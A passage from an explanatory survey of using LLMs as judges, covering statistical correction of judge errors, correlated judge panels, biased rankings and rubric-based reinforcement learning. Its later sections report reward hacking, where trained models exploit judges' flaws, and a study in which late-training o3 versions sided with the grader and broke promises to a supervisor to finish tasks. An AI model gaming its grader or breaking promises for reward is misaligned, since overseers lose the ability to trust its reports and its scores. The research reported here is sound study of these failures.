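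| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

Rogan–Gladen's perfect coverage is worth little here because an interval 0.76 wide allows almost any win rate. PPI++ didn't do especially well either. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. This is plausible given that J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

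*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a clearer gain in estimating what share of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. Thirty human-labelled searches alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 searches judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50 for $946, and using Claude 3 Haiku instead reduced it to 3.86 for $79. Because standard errors fall with the square root of the number of labels, Sonnet's judgments made the 30 labelled searches as informative as about 48, at more than $50 for each label saved. Most of that spending was unnecessary, since judging 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per search.

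Divekar also used the method to compare three versions of a live search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments. The raw scores couldn't separate the versions because the judge overrated all of them. One version came out ahead on the corrected scores, and a trial with real customers confirmed the ranking.

Paying for a stronger judge is sometimes simpler than correcting a weak one. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, correcting a cheap judge was the more cost-effective way to find most of the best answers, but a leading model found all of them for about $0.42.

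### One calibration for two systems

A developer comparing two systems may want to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use the results for both. Suppose each system answers correctly 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of each system's correct answers. It rejects 60% of the first system's wrong answers but 80% of the second's, perhaps because the second system's mistakes are easier to spot.

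| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% |
| Corrected with the first system's labels | 60% | 44% |
| Corrected with its own labels | 60% | 60% |

The judge's raw scores differ by eight points between two systems whose true scores are equal. Applying the first system's calibration to both doubles this false gap to 16 points, because the correction divides the difference between the raw scores by J, which is 0.5 for the first system. Judging more answers would only make the developer more confident in the false gap.

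Fiedler (2026) found this failure in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
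| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In every row, the 95% intervals for the raw scores and for the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so a developer using either would have concluded that Qwen was better. Using separate labels with Rogan–Gladen removed this false confidence, but the interval for biology with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but exaggerated its lead.

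Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system before trusting a shared correction. In biology, this check would have clearly shown a problem, since Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. But in mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still produced a false winner. When two systems are nearly equal, even a small difference in J can cause an error larger than the true gap between them.

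Calibrating the judge separately for two systems takes twice as many labels as sharing one calibration, and each new system needs new labels. A new judge doesn't need new labels, because it can score the answers that people have already labelled. A developer who hopes to share a calibration between systems still needs some labels from each one to check that sharing is safe, so sharing saves fewer labels than it first appears. A judge's accuracy can also vary within one system's answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this by letting the error rates differ between groups of answers.

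### At most twice the labels

No better formula will make a weak judge save a large share of the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, first prove that the gain from any unbiased correction is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A value of 1.5 means that 100 human labels, together with the judge, are as good as 150 alone. For the judge in the running example, ρ² is 0.29 and the limit is 1.4, so 200 labels are worth 280.

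Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are right, and a the share that the judge grades correctly. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as without a judge, however many answers the judge scores.

If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 90% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong. A judge with the same accuracy is much more useful if it rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones, though half of its rejections are mistakes. Its ρ² is 0.44, so human labels combined with its verdicts are as informative as 1.8 times as many human labels alone. As the model improves, wrong answers become rarer, and a judge that makes as many mistakes as the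 model can't single them out.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both the true score and the judge's verdict are yes or no. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI when the judge gives probabilities.
- People label a random sample of the answers. Sampling some kinds of answer more heavily could do slightly better.
- The correction must be unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. A developer who already knew the judge's error rates would need fewer labels.
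- Judging is about as hard as answering. Otherwise a judge can be more accurate than a model that is better at the task itself.

The last assumption is the easiest to avoid, for example when the judge can test a program by running it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises to 20. The theorem is most restrictive when a developer has no such test and the newest model is better than any available judge.

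In experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the possible gain stayed below 2 except when leading judges of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4 never reached 2 on MT-Bench. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain, but not above 2 for the strongest models. Divekar's gain of 1.6 is in the same range.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If nearly all the answers are good, a judge that gives random verdicts can agree with people most of the time, but it saves no labels because its verdicts don't correlate with the truth.

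### Why nine judges can count as two

Repeated votes by one judge can't remove the mistakes it makes every time. A panel of different models could outvote such mistakes, but only if its members made different ones. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors correlate at φ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The panel is therefore equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. When φ is 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6.

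That value of φ comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which studied nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on a set of items that were each labelled by 100 people. Kohli also ran tests on two related datasets and on pairs of answers from RewardBench.

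| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Panel's worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Pairs of answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% on the MNLI items. When all nine judges agreed on one of these items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems. Choosing one judge from each family did not help. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, apart from one unstable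 method that did better on RewardBench and worse elsewhere.

Some of the answers counted as shared errors may instead reflect a common interpretation of the labels that differs from people's. The judges called far more pairs contradictory than people did, and the correct answer was the majority view on sentences that people often dispute. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The same pattern appears in RewardBench, where the task is closer to ordinary judging.

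A panel can still be sensible for a developer who has no human labels and so can't identify the best single judge. On MNLI, the panel scored 72.0%, while the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat the expected score of a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points. Five judges provided 90% of the benefit of nine, so there is little reason to pay for more than five.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, August 2026) found similar repetition in judges' scores for simulated debates, a freer kind of writing. It analysed the scores that six leading models of 2024 and 2025 gave to 4,000 debate responses. On three of the four criteria, any two judges' scores correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.91. The correlation between the two Claude models' scores averaged 0.84 across all four criteria.

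Comparing the judges with human annotators reveals a fault that high correlations among the judges alone don't, since good judges should also agree with one another. In one debate, a user argued that the Earth is round, and the system, which was supposed to argue back, agreed. The annotators failed its response on all four criteria, but all six judges passed it on all four. On Quality, the criterion that covers truth and supporting evidence, the judges' F1 scores against the annotators were between 0.21 and 0.29, lower than the 0.38 scored by a baseline that apparently passed every response.

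One method estimated the judges' accuracy on Quality at 0.69, using only their agreement with one another. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but a developer who saw only this estimate would have had no sign of the problem. The annotators may have defined Quality unusually narrowly, since they passed every response from a simple baseline system but at most 31% of those from any of the six leading models. Either way, the judges' agreement did not show what the annotators were looking for.

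Smaller Llama judges correlated much less with the leading models, at 0.17 to 0.27, which made their votes less redundant but not more accurate. A developer can treat a panel's majority verdict as a single judge and correct it with human labels. This can remove a shared error from the average score, even though the panel itself can't detect the error.

### A minimum check before using a judge

Norman and colleagues turned the results of their 21-judge comparison into a five-step protocol. The table lists the steps, with an example of what each would catch and what it could miss.

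| Step | Would catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report Cohen's kappa beside raw agreement | High agreement that comes from one very common label | Errors that all favour the same system |
| Judge pairs in both orders and report position bias | A steady preference for one position | Flips that cancel out, as with Minimax M2.7 |
| Repeat at least three times at temperature zero, without stored replies | Verdicts that change at random | Mistakes the judge repeats every time |
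| Use at least two benchmarks, one of preferences and one of correct answers | Judges that do well on only one kind, such as Llama 3.3 70B | Weakness on the developer's own material |
| If repeatability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 | Judges that are stable but biased | Other stable biases, such as self-preference |

The last step needs no new measurements, but it stops a developer from presenting a stable judge as a trustworthy one. Two of the judges would have failed it: Qwen 3 8B, with a repeatability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 0.988 and 0.125. Reporting the flip rate as well as the average bias would fill the gap in the second step without extra runs, since the developer has already tested both orders.

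The protocol doesn't require human labels on the answers the developer wants to evaluate. The judge in the two-system example could pass all five steps and still report a gap of eight points between equal systems. Fiedler's reporting checklist covers this case because it includes sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals. Estimating these takes a fair number of labels. If a judge rejected 60% of one system's bad answers and 80% of the other's, a developer with 100 labelled answers from each system, 40 of them bad, would miss the difference about half of the time, because it would be only twice its standard error.

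## What goes wrong when judges rank and train other models?

Averaging a judge's scores over many prompts mostly cancels its random errors but not a consistent preference for one model's answers, so a larger test can make a wrong ranking look certain. A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In one experiment from August 2026, the training judge's score rose to 72% while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

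### More prompts and the wrong winner

Suppose model A is better than model B by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but the judge adds 5 points to B's answers for style. On average, the judge then scores B 2 points higher than A. If the score difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the average difference over n prompts has a standard error of 20/√n.

| Prompts | B's measured lead, with 95% interval | Chance that the judge ranks A first |
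|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 ± 3.9 points | 16% |
| 400 | 2 ± 2.0 points | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2 ± 0.4 points | Almost zero |

With 100 prompts, the developer would correctly report that the test had not settled which model was better. With 10,000, the interval would be far from zero, and the worse model would seem to have clearly won. Adding prompts can't expose or correct for the 5 extra points, because the interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were selected. The developer could measure those points and correct for them by having people label both models' answers.

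The same bias would do little harm if A were better by 20 points, since A would still lead by 15. A developer who knows roughly how large a judge's biases are can therefore trust only the wide gaps on a leaderboard. Some errors are too large for this approach to work. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) confirmed in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that several open judges have accepted text that contains no answer at all.

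### A ranking that survived flipped verdicts

Other rankings are reliable even though many of the verdicts behind them are not. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, built a benchmark of investment research and used judges to rank 4,212 questions, rather than models, by difficulty. For about 77,000 pairs, three judges each chose the harder question and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. The researchers combined the three verdicts and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise results into one score per item. They weighted each verdict by its confidence, using 0.3 for the lowest level, 1.0 for the middle and 1.3 for the highest.

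The researchers then had the judges compare 20,000 of the pairs again in the opposite order. The combined verdict changed for 7% of these pairs overall, 28% of the closest calls and 2% of the most confident ones. The ranking fitted to the swapped verdicts still had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the original, and 95.4% of the questions stayed in the same group (easy, medium or hard).

The flips had little effect because they were mostly on closely matched pairs, and those verdicts carried less weight. Each question was also in about 35 comparisons, so a few changed verdicts barely altered its score. The scores ranged from −14 to 22, with a typical uncertainty of 0.67, so small shifts mattered little. If the new fit kept the other 57,000 verdicts unchanged, some of the agreement also came from reusing the same data.

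A judge may rate a question as harder because it has a long list of grading criteria, and swapping the order would not reveal this mistake. The difficulty scores correlated at 0.71 with the number of criteria, although the prompt warned judges not to rely on it. But harder questions may simply need more criteria. Some evidence from another benchmark suggests that the ranking is broadly right. On 27 of its questions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the time experts had needed to solve them.

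Ranking models is harder. Showing each model first as often as second roughly evens out a judge's preference for one position, but not its preference for one model's style, which helps that model on every prompt. Models' scores are also often close. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, where three judges vote on whether an answer meets each criterion, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 46.8%, Kimi K3 46.4% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 46.3% with the same set of tools. A one-point bias could reorder them, and the 0.996 for question difficulty is no evidence against such a bias.

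### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce high-reward answers. For open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, developers increasingly use an LLM judge with a rubric as the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists such methods for text, agents, images and audio.

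A common reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marks as met:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7.

A widely used training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average μ, in units of the group's standard deviation σ:

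Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Answers with a positive A, meaning a reward above the average, become more likely, and those with a negative A become less likely. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. A judge that adds 0.1 to all of them does no harm, because the average also rises by 0.1. But if it adds 0.3 to the worst answer for its tidy layout, that answer's reward of 0.6 is above the new average of 0.575, and training makes similar answers more likely. General leniency therefore matters much less in training than an error that favours some answers to a prompt over others.

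### Two judges that moved apart

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when this training runs for a long time. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions from other benchmarks and had both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every answer during training.

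On the medical test, both judges' scores for the 8B model rose at first. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the gold judge's score fell much further, by 21.5 points from its peak.

If one judge's score rises while the other's falls, at least one judge's errors must be changing as the model's answers change. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern. If the true quality is q, and the judges' scores are q + b and q + g with b and g fixed, the gap is always b − g and the two scores rise and fall together. Fixed sensitivity and specificity can't produce it either. They can change the size of the gap, but the score of any judge that does better than guessing still rises and falls with quality.

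The curves alone don't show which judge's scoring changed. The training judge may have become more lenient as the model learned what that judge rewards, but the gold judge is also a language model and could have become harsher towards a new style of writing. The first explanation seems more likely because the answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to the science questions ran up to the length limit. The study has no human ratings of the answers, which would be the best way to check how far their quality fell.

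A high training score may make the problem worse. Late in the run, the 8B model's average reward on the medical training questions was 98%, which left almost no room for improvement by the judge's standard. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so it magnifies the small differences that remain, including scoring mistakes. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces this kind of failure to rewards that can't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. Shen and colleagues' judges also showed this weakness on close pairs.

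### How much did the remedy help?

Yang and colleagues remove a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a prompt, so the answers' rewards stay comparable. Varying the criteria between steps is meant to keep a stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion from earning credit every time. The table gives the gold judge's scores for the 8B model.

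| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing half of the criteria raised scores late in training by about 2 points on medicine and 7 on science. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. Across three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, the late score improved in 11 of 12 cases and stayed the same in the other. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

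Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped more than dropping criteria independently, because a remaining duplicate can keep rewarding the same habit. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the sampled answers differed most led to a late medical score of 27.0%, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

A developer who checks the model with a gold judge can also keep the version that scored highest. On science, that version scored 67.5% without dropout, about 10 points above the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford such checks or doesn't know when to stop training.

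### Stronger judges and longer answers

A stronger training judge removes much of this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 together as the gold standard. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit from the training judge, and calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three gold judges rejected.

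With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never made, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

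Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no gold judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference closely followed the gold judges' scores during training (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of their peak. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

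A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges that applied the rubric preferred its answers, while judges asked for an overall verdict without the rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but the judges without the rubric found them less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

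The likely reason is that most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including a particular point. None of the criteria had a negative weight, so an extra claim could earn credit and would rarely lose any. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that such answers tended to get lower overall ratings. They did not vary length on its own, so the study doesn't show that length caused the lower ratings. The judges without the rubric are also models, but judges with a length bias usually favour longer answers, so these judges' preference for the shorter ones is harder to dismiss.

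### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers have to infer a judge's bias from its disagreements with other judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time on either instruction-following or medical questions, for a total of eight settings.

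The model came to exploit the bias in six of them. The total reward kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern, but here the source of the undeserved credit was known. Training without a planted bias raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3. When the model exploited a planted bias, the score ended between 23.7 and 27.3, below its starting point. On the medical benchmark, the score started at 42.8 and ended at 47.4 with unbiased training and between 36.1 and 44.4 in the biased runs.

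Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It usually began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, since training for quality then made the feature more common too. A model would therefore find a preference for headings or citations especially easily, because good answers often have them. However, this pattern comes from only six runs, and the planted bonus was large, whereas a real judge's biases may be weaker and are mixed together.

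### Which errors does training find?

A judge can have a serious flaw that training never exploits, because the model never happens to write the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues used this idea in November 2026 to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They multiplied two rates, both measured before training:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

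Suppose each training step uses 256 answers. If the judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the model writes it only once in 10,000 answers, the judge will reward it about 0.02 times per step on average. If the judge accepts another kind only 30% of the time, but it makes up 4% of the answers, the judge will reward it about 3 times per step. Training is far more likely to reinforce the second kind, even though the judge is better at catching it.

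Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction in 36 main runs with seven judges that compared mathematics answers with a known solution. Models exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's habits alone predicted it in 2. For six further runs, the researchers chose flaws for which exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

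Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judge was safe for training. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited on hard problems in all three runs, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted two kinds of empty answer much more often, but this weakness hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary answers.

All the exploitation occurred on problems the model rarely solved. On such problems, an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group, so it is far above the average and has about 2.6 times the effect of an undeserved reward on an easy problem. This is a problem for developers, who often want to train on problems a model can't yet solve.

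The method is still far from a general safety check. It has been tested on only one model with 1.5 billion parameters, using short mathematical answers and 14 known kinds of flaw that the researchers had planted in the model's earlier training data. Without this planting, the model produced the flaws too rarely to start exploiting any of them within 300 training steps. Exposure predicts only the first flaw the model exploits, and in several runs another flaw later replaced it.

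### Models that side with the grader

A model can drift towards what a judge rewards without knowing that a judge exists. It might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this second behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of one training run, before any safety training.

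They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

gap = share using double marks when the grader wants them − share using double marks when users want them

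A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the early to the late stages, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other.

A second experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives these rates of broken promises:

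| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it less honest. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. Its honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed would earn a reward. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

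The grader in these documents was an automatic program for marking code, so the study doesn't measure how models respond to LLM judges that score essays or summaries. If models do respond to LLM judges in the same way, a gold judge would also be a less reliable check. A model that recognises the gold judge and guesses its preferences could write for that judge too, and a high score from both judges would then be poor evidence that the answer was good.
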